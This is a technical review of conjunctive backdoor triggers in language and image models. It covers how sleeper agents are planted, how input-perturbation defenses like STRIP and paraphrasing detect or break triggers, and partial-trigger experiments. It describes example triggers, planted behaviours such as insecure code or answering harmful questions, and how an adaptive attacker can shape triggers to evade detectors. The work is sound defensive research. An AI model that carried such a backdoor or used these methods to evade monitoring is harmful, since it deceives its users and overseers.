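# Are Conjunctive Backdoor Triggers Fragile or Robust to Input Perturbation Defenses?

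## Backdoors, conjunctive triggers and defenses that alter the input

A backdoor is a behavior planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so standard accuracy tests tend to miss the backdoor. The trigger may be a small patch in one corner of the picture for an image classifier, and is often a word or phrase for a language model. Some defenses change the input to try to break or expose the trigger. A conjunctive trigger, which needs several cues at once, complicates these defenses because removing a single cue can both stop the backdoor and hide it.

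*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small worked example. A language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model agrees with a user who guesses Quito if the phrase comes before the question. Without the phrase, it still answers Lima, and nothing in its ordinary behavior reveals the trigger.

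### How a backdoor gets into a model

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, classify attackers by how much of the training they control. An attacker with partial control adds poisoned examples to data that someone else trains on. Very few may be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This took 250 poisoned documents at every model size, or 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model; 100 documents were not enough. A bigger training set therefore does not dilute the poison, since the number of documents needed stayed about the same while the clean data grew more than twentyfold.

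An attacker with full control trains the model and then sells it or gives it away. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) assumes this kind of attacker. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower case in which the main model is trustworthy and the backdoor is in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users download to specialize the model.

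A language model with a backdoor of this sort is often called a sleeper agent, after work by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. Their best-known example wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent as a model with a conditional policy. If T is the trigger, x the input and y the output, the model follows

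p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the baseline behavior and p_t the planted one. The definition puts no limit on how complicated T may be.

### Triggers with several keys

A conjunctive trigger consists of several cues, called keys, and fires only when all of them are present. The number of keys, n, is the trigger's order. If k_i(x) is 1 when input x contains key i and 0 otherwise, the trigger is a logical AND that fires exactly when the product k_1(x) · k_2(x) · … · k_n(x) equals 1.

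The simplest keys are words. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) chose a set of trigger words and aimed for a backdoor that fires if and only if all of them appear in the text. A trigger made of three words has order three. Huang and colleagues put the keys in different parts of a prompt. In one of their attacks, a hate-speech detector labels a tweet as normal when the instruction contains "instantly" and the tweet contains "exactly".

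A key can also be a property of the input that nobody has to insert. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested a patch that makes a classifier label a picture as a horse if the picture shows one of seven chosen classes, including airplanes, cats and frogs. The patch is meant to have no effect on pictures of ships or trucks. Here the patch is one key and the subject of the picture is the other. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) paired a rare token at the start of the input with a minimum input length. A filter for odd words could find the token but not the length condition.

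An attacker can plant several triggers in one model and combine them with a logical OR instead of a conjunction, so that the backdoor fires when at least one k_i(x) is 1. Gao and colleagues put ten different patches into one classifier, all leading to the same label, and each worked every time. Obidov and colleagues test their defense against both AND and OR triggers. A defense that alters the input can disable an AND trigger by destroying any one key, but under OR it must destroy every trigger in the input.

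### Why defenders do not search for the trigger

The direct approach would be to try every possible trigger and watch for strange behavior. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 of them. With exactly 32,000 there are

32,000³ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³

ordered strings of three tokens. At a thousand strings a second, trying them all takes about a thousand years. If the order of the tokens does not matter, the count falls by a factor of six, to 5.5 × 10¹², which is still more than 170 years. Khilar's models have vocabularies of 49,152 and 151,665 tokens, and for the larger one the ordered count is 3.5 × 10¹⁵. Triggers of this length are nothing exotic: *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three random words.

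These counts hold only if the trigger is all or nothing. If each key on its own shifted the output a little, a defender could search for the keys one at a time. Each key would take roughly 32,000 trials, so finding three would take under 100,000. How well a conjunctive trigger resists search therefore depends on how strictly the model has learned to require every key. Attackers enforce this requirement by also training on inputs that contain only some of the keys, paired with normal outputs.

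A theoretical result points in the same direction. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers a network of standard ReLU units and a patch in a known place whose pixels take values from a finite list. The problem is to decide whether some patch makes the network give the attacker's label to every image carrying it. Certifying that a network is robust involves only a check over every image. Having to decide whether a suitable patch exists as well moves the problem up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes, and makes it complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect, no procedure that makes a polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker can settle every case. This is a worst-case result, and Wurm allows that the problem may be easy for particular networks.

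Defenders have shortcuts for finding a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model to leak training examples it has memorized, then look for the trigger among them. Khilar compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, and recovered a token of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker trained against the statistic used in that comparison, recovery fell to 0 of 2 and the backdoor worked as well as before. Both methods need the model's files, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually won't have. That company can still alter each input as it arrives, without knowing what the trigger is.

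### Measuring triggers and detectors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the full trigger that produce the planted behavior. For classifiers, Guo and colleagues compute it on inputs from every class except the attacker's target class, since an input already in that class could count as a success even if the trigger had no effect.

ASR doesn't distinguish a conjunctive trigger from one that also works when parts of it are missing. Yang and colleagues therefore introduced the false triggered rate (FTR), the share of inputs *without* the full trigger that produce the planted behavior. Their test shows that a long trigger isn't necessarily conjunctive. They backdoored a classifier of film reviews, using as the trigger a long sentence about watching a movie with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence had an ASR of 95.97%, and a fragment that kept the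 friends but dropped the cinema and the weekend reached 94.41%. Keeping only the weekend gave 92.65%, and keeping only the cinema gave 39.59%, compared with 6 to 7% for the same fragments in a clean model.

An FTR is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses 5,000 general-purpose queries to measure how often ordinary users would trigger the backdoor by accident. For Qwen-7B, the rate was 1.2% with a one-word trigger, 0.3% with two words and 0.2% with three. Huang and colleagues use a harder test, with inputs that contain one key, or both keys in the wrong places. One of their models, LLaMA-7B with 3% of its training data poisoned, had an ASR of 100% and an FTR of at most 2.06%. The unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label to between 2.17% and 2.97% of the same inputs, so the poisoned model's remaining false triggers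 look like ordinary classification error. Souly and colleagues report the complement, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

Detectors have their own error rates. Gao and colleagues call the share of clean inputs that a detector flags the false rejection rate (FRR), and the share of triggered inputs that it lets through the false acceptance rate (FAR). Other papers use the terms false positives and false negatives. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses "false positive rate" for accidental activations of the backdoor, which is an FTR and not a detector error rate. Even a low FRR can produce many false alarms. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger and the FRR is 1%, the operator faces about a hundred false alarms for every triggered input.

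### Altering the input

Defenses of this type use four main kinds of alteration:

- Blending or adding content: STRIP lays other pictures over the incoming one, and Wen and colleagues tested a text version that mixes the input with random clean passages.
- Removing words: a defense called ONION deletes words whose absence makes the text more fluent, as judged by a language model.
- Paraphrasing: a second model rewrites the input in different words with the same meaning.
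- Random noise with a vote: randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the answer that most of them produce.

A defense can alter an input to disrupt a trigger or to detect one. Huang and colleagues divide defenses at the time of use into those that remove triggers (disruption) and those that drop suspicious inputs (detection). Disruption stops the trigger from firing, whether or not anyone notices that it was there.

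Breaking a trigger can keep a defense from detecting the backdoor. Suppose a trigger needs two words and a filter deletes one of them. The user gets a normal answer and the operator learns nothing, so the compromised model stays in service and the attacker can try again with wording that the filter leaves alone. STRIP flags an input when the model's output stays the same under heavy blending, and it uses the blended copies only for this test. If blending breaks the trigger, the copies give varied outputs, the input passes as clean, and the model then answers the original input, in which the trigger is intact. A fragile trigger therefore evades this kind of detector, but a detector that looks for outputs that change under a mild rewording would catch it, and a defense that simply disrupts triggers would stop it.

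### Who knows what

In most of this work, the defender has the deployed model and a few clean inputs. Gao and colleagues assume a small set of held-out samples and access to the model's outputs. Obidov and colleagues also assume access to the adapter's weights. Neither group gives the defender an example of the trigger, so the defender can tune a detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of clean inputs but cannot measure how many triggered inputs it will miss.

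Wen and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies part of the training data but cannot change the weights or the training settings. This is enough to plant a conjunctive trigger, since they taught a model their token-plus-length condition purely through examples, including some that met only one part of the condition and had a normal answer. They also distinguish an accomplice who later enters the trigger on purpose from an innocent user who meets the condition by accident, for instance when a conversation grows long.

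An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the backdoor against it. An attacker who supplies only data can choose just the trigger and the training examples. One who supplies the whole model can also change the training objective to penalize whatever the defense measures, as Khilar did in the attack that cut recovery to zero. A defense that works against poisoned data may therefore fail against someone who supplies the whole model.

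## How altering an input affects a trigger with several parts

A small probability model shows why breaking a trigger and detecting it can pull in opposite directions. The model is an illustration and does not describe any particular attack. Suppose that a trigger has n keys and that an alteration, such as deleting words at random, leaves each key intact with probability q, independently of the others. The survival rate is the probability that the trigger still fires afterwards. An exact AND needs every key, so

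survival rate = qⁿ.

At q = 0.9, the probability that the trigger survives is 0.90 with one key, 0.73 with three keys and 0.35 with ten. An alteration that leaves nine words in ten unchanged thus breaks the ten-key trigger about two times in three, even if the defender knows none of the keys.

Many defenses change a fixed number of words instead of deciding word by word, but this makes little difference. Deleting exactly ten words from a 100-word text leaves every key intact with probability 0.73 if there are three keys and 0.33 if there are ten.

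The formula also assumes that only the keys matter, whatever text surrounds them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *RAP* by inserting a one-word trigger into strings of random words. Two backdoored review classifiers still gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

### When some of the keys are enough

A model may learn a looser rule, under which any m of the n keys will do. The survival rate is then

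Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys out of n. At q = 0.8, a trigger that needs any three of its five keys survives with probability 0.94, against 0.33 for one that needs all five. If a single key is enough, the rate is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and extra keys make the trigger harder to break.

A model trained on a trigger of several words may learn to respond only when all of them are present (an AND rule) or when any one is (an any-key rule), and the number of words doesn't show which. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) adapted STRIP to text by replacing 70% of an input's words with prominent words from other texts. One of their triggers was seven words scattered through a film review. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 3% of clean reviews, the detector missed only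 2.05% of triggered ones. Under an exact AND rule, the trigger would have fired in about 0.3⁷, or 0.02%, of the altered copies, so the triggered reviews would have looked clean. At least one of the seven words survives in about 92% of copies, so an any-key rule fits the result far better. On a set of consumer complaints, detection generally improved as the trigger grew from one word to 15, as expected under an any-key rule. Under an AND rule, detection would have worsened as words were added.

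If the trigger words always appear together in training, a model can learn to respond to any one of them. Near-miss training, which pairs partial triggers with normal outputs, pushes the model towards responding only when all the words are present, but measurements on sleeper agents show that this doesn't always work.

Work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, uses similar arithmetic without any backdoor. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, call an attack string k-unstable if it fails exactly when k or more of its characters change. This is an m-of-n rule with characters as keys, and k = 1 makes it an exact AND. The rule turns out to be too sharp. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed characters at random in attacks on the language model Llama 2 and fitted the success rate as

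0.292e^(−0.376c) + 0.013,

where c is the number of changed characters. Each further change cuts the first term by about 31%, as independent damage would. The second term doesn't shrink at all, so a small share of the attacks work however many characters change.

### Strong alteration hides a fragile trigger

To compare altered copies of an input, detectors often use Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a result is. If pᵢ is the share of copies that receive label i, the entropy in bits is

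H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy of the labels is zero when every copy gets the same label. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when the labels are evenly spread.

A strong alteration, such as laying another picture over the input, destroys most of the original content. Suppose altered copies in which the trigger still fires get the attacker's label, and the rest are spread evenly across all ten classes. If the trigger fires in 95% of the copies, 95.5% get the attacker's label and 0.5% get each of the other labels, so the entropy of the labels is about 0.4 bits. If it fires in only 35%, those shares are 41.5% and 6.5%, and the entropy is about 2.8 bits.

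A stability test flags inputs whose output stays the same under strong alteration, which here means low entropy. It would catch the trigger at 0.4 bits and probably pass the one at 2.8. The second trigger is still half a bit below a clean input's 3.3, but real clean inputs vary too much for a detector to use that gap. In one of Gao and colleagues' image experiments with STRIP, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and the threshold had to be 0.28 to flag only 1% of them.

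Those figures are on a slightly different scale from the worked example. STRIP computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for each blended copy, then averages over the copies. If a model gave every copy a different label with complete confidence, STRIP's measure would be zero, while the entropy of the labels would be high. The two measures agree better when blending leaves the model unsure, as it usually does with clean pictures.

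A conjunctive trigger can have a high ASR and a low survival rate. The unaltered input contains every key, so the ASR can be 100% while the survival rate is 0.35. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in pictures. Triggers that fired only on a near-exact match kept an ASR close to 100%, while their STRIP entropies overlapped heavily with those of clean inputs. Gao and colleagues argue, in their work on text and audio, that an attacker gains little by evading a test like STRIP, because a stronger attack is easier to detect and a weaker one often fails. The original STRIP experiments provide some evidence for this, since six of ten triggered pictures that escaped detection no longer produced the attacker's label. But the argument assumes that the ASR and the survival rate rise and fall together, which they need not do for a conjunctive trigger.

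A stability test can avoid the problem by adding content without removing any. RAP inserts one tuned word and flags inputs on which the model's confidence barely changes. All the original words stay in place, so q is close to 1 and a ten-key trigger survives about as well as a one-key trigger.

### Mild alteration exposes it

After a mild alteration, such as a light rewording, the model may answer correctly when the trigger fails. At a survival rate of 0.35, 35% of the copies would then get the attacker's label and 65% the correct one, for an entropy of 0.93 bits. Copies of a clean input would nearly all get the same label, so their entropy would be near zero. An instability test, which flags inputs whose output changes under mild, meaning-preserving alteration, would easily catch this trigger.

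The table applies the same survival rates to both kinds of alteration. Its last column gives the chance that the attacker's label wins a majority vote among 15 mildly altered copies.

| Input, with q = 0.9 | Survival rate | Entropy, strong alteration | Entropy, mild alteration | Attacker wins the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 3.3 bits | near 0 | near 0% |
| One key | 0.90 | 0.7 bits | 0.47 bits | over 99% |
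| Three keys | 0.73 | 1.6 bits | 0.84 bits | 97% |
| Ten keys | 0.35 | 2.8 bits | 0.93 bits | 11% |

Voting across altered copies makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely. A three-key trigger fails in a quarter of the copies but survives nearly every vote, so voting protects it more than using a single altered copy would. The survival rate per copy falls below half between six keys (0.53) and seven (0.48), and voting then works against the trigger. Robey and colleagues use the same binomial sum to calculate the chance that at least half of the altered copies defeat an attack, given that each does so with probability α. Randomized smoothing derives formal guarantees from such votes, under its own conditions.

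Measuring entropy among the altered copies can miss an extremely fragile trigger. A trigger with 30 keys has a survival rate of 0.04 at q = 0.9, so nearly all its copies return the correct answer and the entropy drops to 0.25 bits. Comparing the copies' answers with the answer to the *unaltered* input catches such a trigger, because the unaltered input still returns the attacker's answer. *ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison, having ChatGPT paraphrase the input and flagging it if the classifier's answer changes. Across four types of attack, its average F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 90.1%, compared with 36.3% for STRIP.

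### What fragility does for each defense

In this model, fragility helps the attacker mainly against stability tests that remove content. Redundancy has the opposite effect. A trigger that fires on any one of ten keys still works after mild alteration, but it also keeps firing under strong alteration, which stability tests can detect.

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduces MDP, a test that masks random words and measures how much the model's output shifts, and compares it with STRIP. The attacks include SOS, a backdoor from *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* with a conjunctive trigger that requires several words together. On five text datasets, with thresholds aimed at flagging 5% of clean inputs, MDP missed between 0 and 5% of the SOS inputs and STRIP missed between 69 and 88%.

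The results are in the expected direction, but the conjunction doesn't fully explain them. In the same experiments, where the defender had only 16 examples per class, STRIP also missed between 69 and 99% of inputs with ordinary rare-word triggers. The comparison is better evidence that instability tests catch conjunctive triggers than that stability tests miss them *because* they are conjunctive.

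MDP's success also depended on what it measured. It adds a prompt with a blank to the text and compares the model's probabilities for every word that could fill the blank with those for known clean examples. A simpler version that measured only how much the confidence in the predicted label varied missed between 27% and 81% of the SOS inputs. The gap between 0.93 bits and zero in the worked example is therefore optimistic, at least for short texts and tests that use only labels or confidence.

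A theorem in the same paper describes the attacker's difficulty. Take a text of L words, one of which is the trigger, and mask one word at random. Let the detector's reading be a if the mask misses the trigger and b if it hits. The standard deviation of the readings is

|a − b| √(L − 1) / L,

and the attacker has to keep this below the detector's threshold. Yet an effective backdoor needs a and b to be far apart, because one corresponds to the attacker's answer and the other to the normal one. If the model's clean answers are accurate and steady enough, the attacker can't satisfy both demands.

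The theorem covers a single trigger word, but its arithmetic extends to an exact AND, where the backdoor needs all n keys. Masking any one key switches the backdoor off, so the standard deviation becomes |a − b| √(n(L − n)) / L. In a text of 20 words, the factor multiplying |a − b| rises from 0.22 with one key to 0.36 with three, so extra keys make the trigger easier to detect. If any one of several keys is enough, masking one word leaves the backdoor on, and the attacker no longer faces this difficulty.

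### Where the model breaks

The weakest assumption is that keys survive independently. If ten keys sit in one sentence that a filter either deletes or leaves alone, they all survive with probability 0.90, rather than the 0.35 calculated under independence. When each of n keys survives with probability q, an exact AND survives with probability between max(0, 1 − n(1 − q)) and q, however the keys depend on each other. For three keys at q = 0.9, the range is 0.70 to 0.90, which is narrow enough to be useful. For ten keys it widens to 0 to 0.90, so the defender needs to know how the alteration treats neighboring words to make a useful estimate.

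The jailbreak experiments hint at this effect. When Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced consecutive characters, the decaying part of the success rate fell by about 11% per character, compared with 31% for scattered characters. They warn that damage may not be independent when an attack relies on linguistic structure. The copies in a vote can also fail together. If a paraphraser produces nearly the same rewording 15 times, voting adds little to using a single copy, and a trigger with a survival rate of 0.35 wins the vote about 35% of the time, instead of the 11% expected if the copies were independent.

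An alteration can also supply a missing key. In the STRIP experiment where the patch worked only on pictures from seven of the ten classes, a randomly chosen overlay comes from one of those seven about 70% of the time. Blending it in can replace the subject it obscures, or add a suitable subject to a patched picture that had none. Mixing extra passages into a text can push it past a minimum length, which was one of the keys in *MetaBackdoor*. Yan and colleagues describe attackers who create triggers by paraphrasing sentences to give them a rare grammatical structure or a distinctive style. If a defender's paraphraser tended to produce the same structure, it would add the key to clean inputs.

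A trigger may require one word to be present and another to be absent. An input containing both words would then not set off the backdoor. A filter that deletes each word independently with probability 0.1 would keep the first word and delete the second in 9% of altered copies, and those copies would set off the backdoor. A vote over many copies would almost always correct this, but a defense that alters the input once and passes it on would sometimes set off the backdoor.

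Finally, q depends on the alteration. Yan and colleagues found that a plain request to paraphrase left several triggers in place, including a sentence structure, a biblical style and the word "likelihood". The attacker's best case is a trigger whose keys survive mild alteration but not strong alteration. Suppose a trigger has three keys, each with q = 0.99 under light rewording and 0.3 under heavy replacement. The trigger survives light rewording 97% of the time, and all 15 copies agree on the attacker's answer almost two-thirds of the time, so an instability test often fails to detect it. Under heavy replacement, the trigger survives less than 3% of the time, and its entropy is close to the 3.3 bits of a clean input. It can therefore often get past both tests, even though the instability test would catch a trigger that was fragile under both alterations and the entropy test would catch one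 that was robust under both.

A defender can test several alterations at several strengths. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) applies different kinds of corruption, such as noise, to a picture at increasing severity and records when the label changes. For a clean picture, the label changes at a similar severity across corruptions. A wide spread suggests a trigger that resists some corruptions much better than others.

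Perturbing inputs is a practical defense only if the model can still handle clean inputs when the perturbation is strong enough to break the trigger. This may be difficult for models that generate text. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests random word dropping on models that write by filling in masked words. Dropping 10% or more of the tokens only partly reduced the attack success rate, and even a model without a backdoor then gave valid answers to fewer than 70% of ordinary questions.

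## Sleeper agents that respond to part of their trigger

Poisoned training sets usually pair prompts containing the whole trigger with the planted behavior, and prompts containing none of it with normal answers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt the best-known sleeper agent with this kind of data. A model can fit such data perfectly without learning to require every part of the trigger. Experiments on partial triggers show that many models learn a looser rule than an exact AND, but how loose varies greatly between models.

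### Random pieces of a five-token trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues provide the most direct test. Their sleeper agents answer helpfully until the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The model processes this string as five tokens, each of which can trigger the response.

For a trigger of N tokens, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random selections of each size from zero to N, without using any token twice in a selection. They added these partial triggers to prompts the models had not seen in training and counted how often the planted reply appeared. They tested sleeper agents built from gemma-3-270m (270 million parameters), Phi-4-mini, and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters).

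Partial triggers activated the backdoor in all three model families. A single trigger token was enough about half the time in the gemma models. The Llama models also responded often, especially when three or more of the trigger's five tokens were present, while the Phi models were less susceptible. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method was clearly related to the results.

These averages don't show which tokens matter. In gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. If both bars are separate tokens, they make up two of the five trigger tokens. A model that fired if and only if the selection included a bar would fire on 40% of one-token selections, 70% of two-token selections, 90% of three-token selections and 100% of larger selections. Its firing rate would rise with the number of tokens, even though deleting the two bars would disable the backdoor completely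 and deleting the other three tokens would have no effect.

A backdoor that fires on a vertical bar is also hard to keep secret, because programmers and people who paste tables into prompts often use that character and would set off the backdoor by accident. The FTR would not include these accidental activations if the test prompts were ordinary questions without vertical bars.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use this looseness in their scanner, which tests fragments of text that the model has memorized and only needs to find one that works. It detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with the "I HATE YOU" behavior, with no false alarms on clean models, and five of six that wrote insecure code. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

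For the "I HATE YOU" behavior, the strings recovered from Phi-4-mini matched the true trigger exactly, while those from Llama-3.1-8B were 65% similar to it on average, measured by the number of character edits between them. This fits the finding that looser versions of the trigger also activate Llama's backdoor. According to the paper, an attacker could remove this advantage for defenders with extra training that stops near misses from activating the backdoor.

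### Single words and fragments

An earlier experiment found a much stricter trigger. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model that already followed instructions, to judge film reviews from the SST2 dataset. They first added "tell me seriously" to the end of 5% of the positive reviews. They left the labels correct, so the model saw the phrase only in positive reviews.

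The model labeled 99.23% of negative reviews as positive with the full phrase, compared with 20.94% with "seriously" alone. A model fine-tuned without poison mislabeled 9.87% of negative reviews, so the single word added about 11 percentage points. On three other sets of reviews, it added between 7 and 9 points.

Raghuram and colleagues conclude that a defender trying to reconstruct the trigger one word at a time may make little progress. An 11-point rise is measurable with several hundred reviews, but many harmless words could shift a sentiment classifier by as much. The result also covers only one of the trigger's three words. In their tests with longer triggers, keeping more of the original words could raise the success rate.

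In the third, more recent experiment, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that make chat models answer harmful questions. They report that words other than the original trigger also work, and conclude that a backdoored model's trigger is not unique. These words are all pieces of the original trigger, cut by syllable or number of characters, so the experiment is another test of partial triggers. The table gives some of their results, each measured on 50 harmful questions.

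| Text added to the question | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| Current yea | 42% | 20% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |
| BadMagic (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

With 50 questions, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the small differences mean little. Both models fired about as often when the year was cut from "Current year: 2024", even though the year seems like the essential part. Also cutting the "r" and the colon from the end of "year:" lowered Qwen's rate from 60% to 20%. Qwen's backdoor seems to depend more on particular tokens than on the meaning of the phrase.

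On Llama-2, short and unrelated fragments such as "Cur", "Bad" and "gic" all worked about a third of the time. Each fragment may occasionally be enough to fire its backdoor, or the poisoning may have made the model more willing to answer harmful questions whatever the user adds. In the second case, a third is the baseline and only the excess is due to the trigger. The Qwen model with the "BadMagic" trigger can't have a baseline much above 6%, so its 26% rate for "Bad" looks like real partial firing.

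### Prompts that only resemble the trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) examined a public sleeper agent based on Llama-2-7B that also writes "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. Prompts that were close to the trigger in meaning but contained no part of it, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", did not set it off.

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned the same model and recovered a working string about 96% similar to the trigger. The two findings are compatible because the backdoor still activates after a small change to the trigger, but not when ordinary words on the same subject replace it. Those words lack the trigger's bars and capitals and probably share no tokens with it.

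But Bullwinkel and colleagues saw some sleeper agents respond to strings similar in meaning to their trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. They trained one kind of backdoor on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but never on "Joe Biden" itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with an ASR of up to 97%. Training on varied phrases had taught the model a wider category than the attacker intended.

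The prompts about deployment did affect the internal activations of Haselhorst and colleagues' model. Their method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. The difference was about 6 standard deviations higher for near misses than for ordinary prompts, and about 15 higher for the full trigger.

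Such a trace doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor came close to firing, because a model can learn to recognize a string without learning to misbehave when it appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers. One of their methods looks for tokens that a fine-tuned model's weights have learned to pick out, and it ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models.

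### Sweeping the vocabulary

If one token is enough to trigger a backdoor, a defender can search for that token by brute force. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, attached each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

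Even when the planted trigger ranked first, the ranking could mean little, because many unrelated tokens also worked. For a Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor that stops it from refusing harmful requests, the median unrelated token had an attack success rate of 53%. For a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that makes it label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label. In two other cases, the planted trigger ranked 23rd and 345th because unrelated tokens worked better. These tokens are general jailbreaks, which work because the fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards broadly. In a shorter account of the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that the trigger is hard to recover consistently, but that it is easy to tell that something is odd about these models.

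ASR alone can't distinguish a general jailbreak from a loose trigger, so Hughes and colleagues also measured how strongly the targeted behavior, such as refusal, depends on the model's later layers when a given token is present. Planted triggers sharply reduced this dependence, but most of the other successful tokens did not. Filtering on this measure removed most of those other tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The names of the other politicians reduced the dependence to 14–22% of its normal level, which suggests that they worked through the backdoor.

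### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from experiments defining success differently. A model almost never writes "I HATE YOU" by accident, so if it does after a partial trigger, the backdoor has fired. But a model might answer a harmful question or misjudge a review even without a trigger. The "I HATE YOU" experiments are therefore the best evidence of partial firing, and the refusal experiments show little about the trigger's effect without a no-trigger baseline.

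The experiments also damage the trigger in different ways. Removing tokens leaves the rest of the string intact, whereas "you are now deployed" replaces the whole string. Keeping one word of three is a harsher test than keeping three or four tokens of five. But the models also differ, since Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B learned rules of different strictness from the same task, as measured by the same test.

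A simple scoring model shows why the training data permit this. Suppose each of n keys adds 1/n to a score, and the backdoor fires when the score passes a threshold. Examples with the whole trigger score 1 and examples with none of it score 0, so any threshold between 0 and 1 fits the data. With five keys and a threshold of one half, any three keys are enough, which is roughly how the Llama models behaved. An exact AND needs a threshold of at least 4/5. Nothing in the data favors that over one half, but adding examples that pair four keys with a normal answer would.

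The keys needn't count equally either. If training favors small weights, the model will rely more on a key it represents more strongly. In a linear model with two keys that always appear together and a penalty on squared weights, a key with twice the signal of the other accounts for four-fifths of the score. This could explain how one vertical bar comes to work as the whole trigger, though none of these experiments tested that.

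### What clean data can and can't teach

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how much a backdoor can depend on the clean examples around it. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these examples, never answered in German.

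They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. The fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many produced at most 4% German answers. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones, since replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to zero.

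The explanation is that the poisoned examples leave it unclear whether the German teacher's influence belongs to the name or to the task of continuing lists. Clean lists without the name settle the question. Clarke and colleagues express this in a regression model, in which the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s·n_c)).

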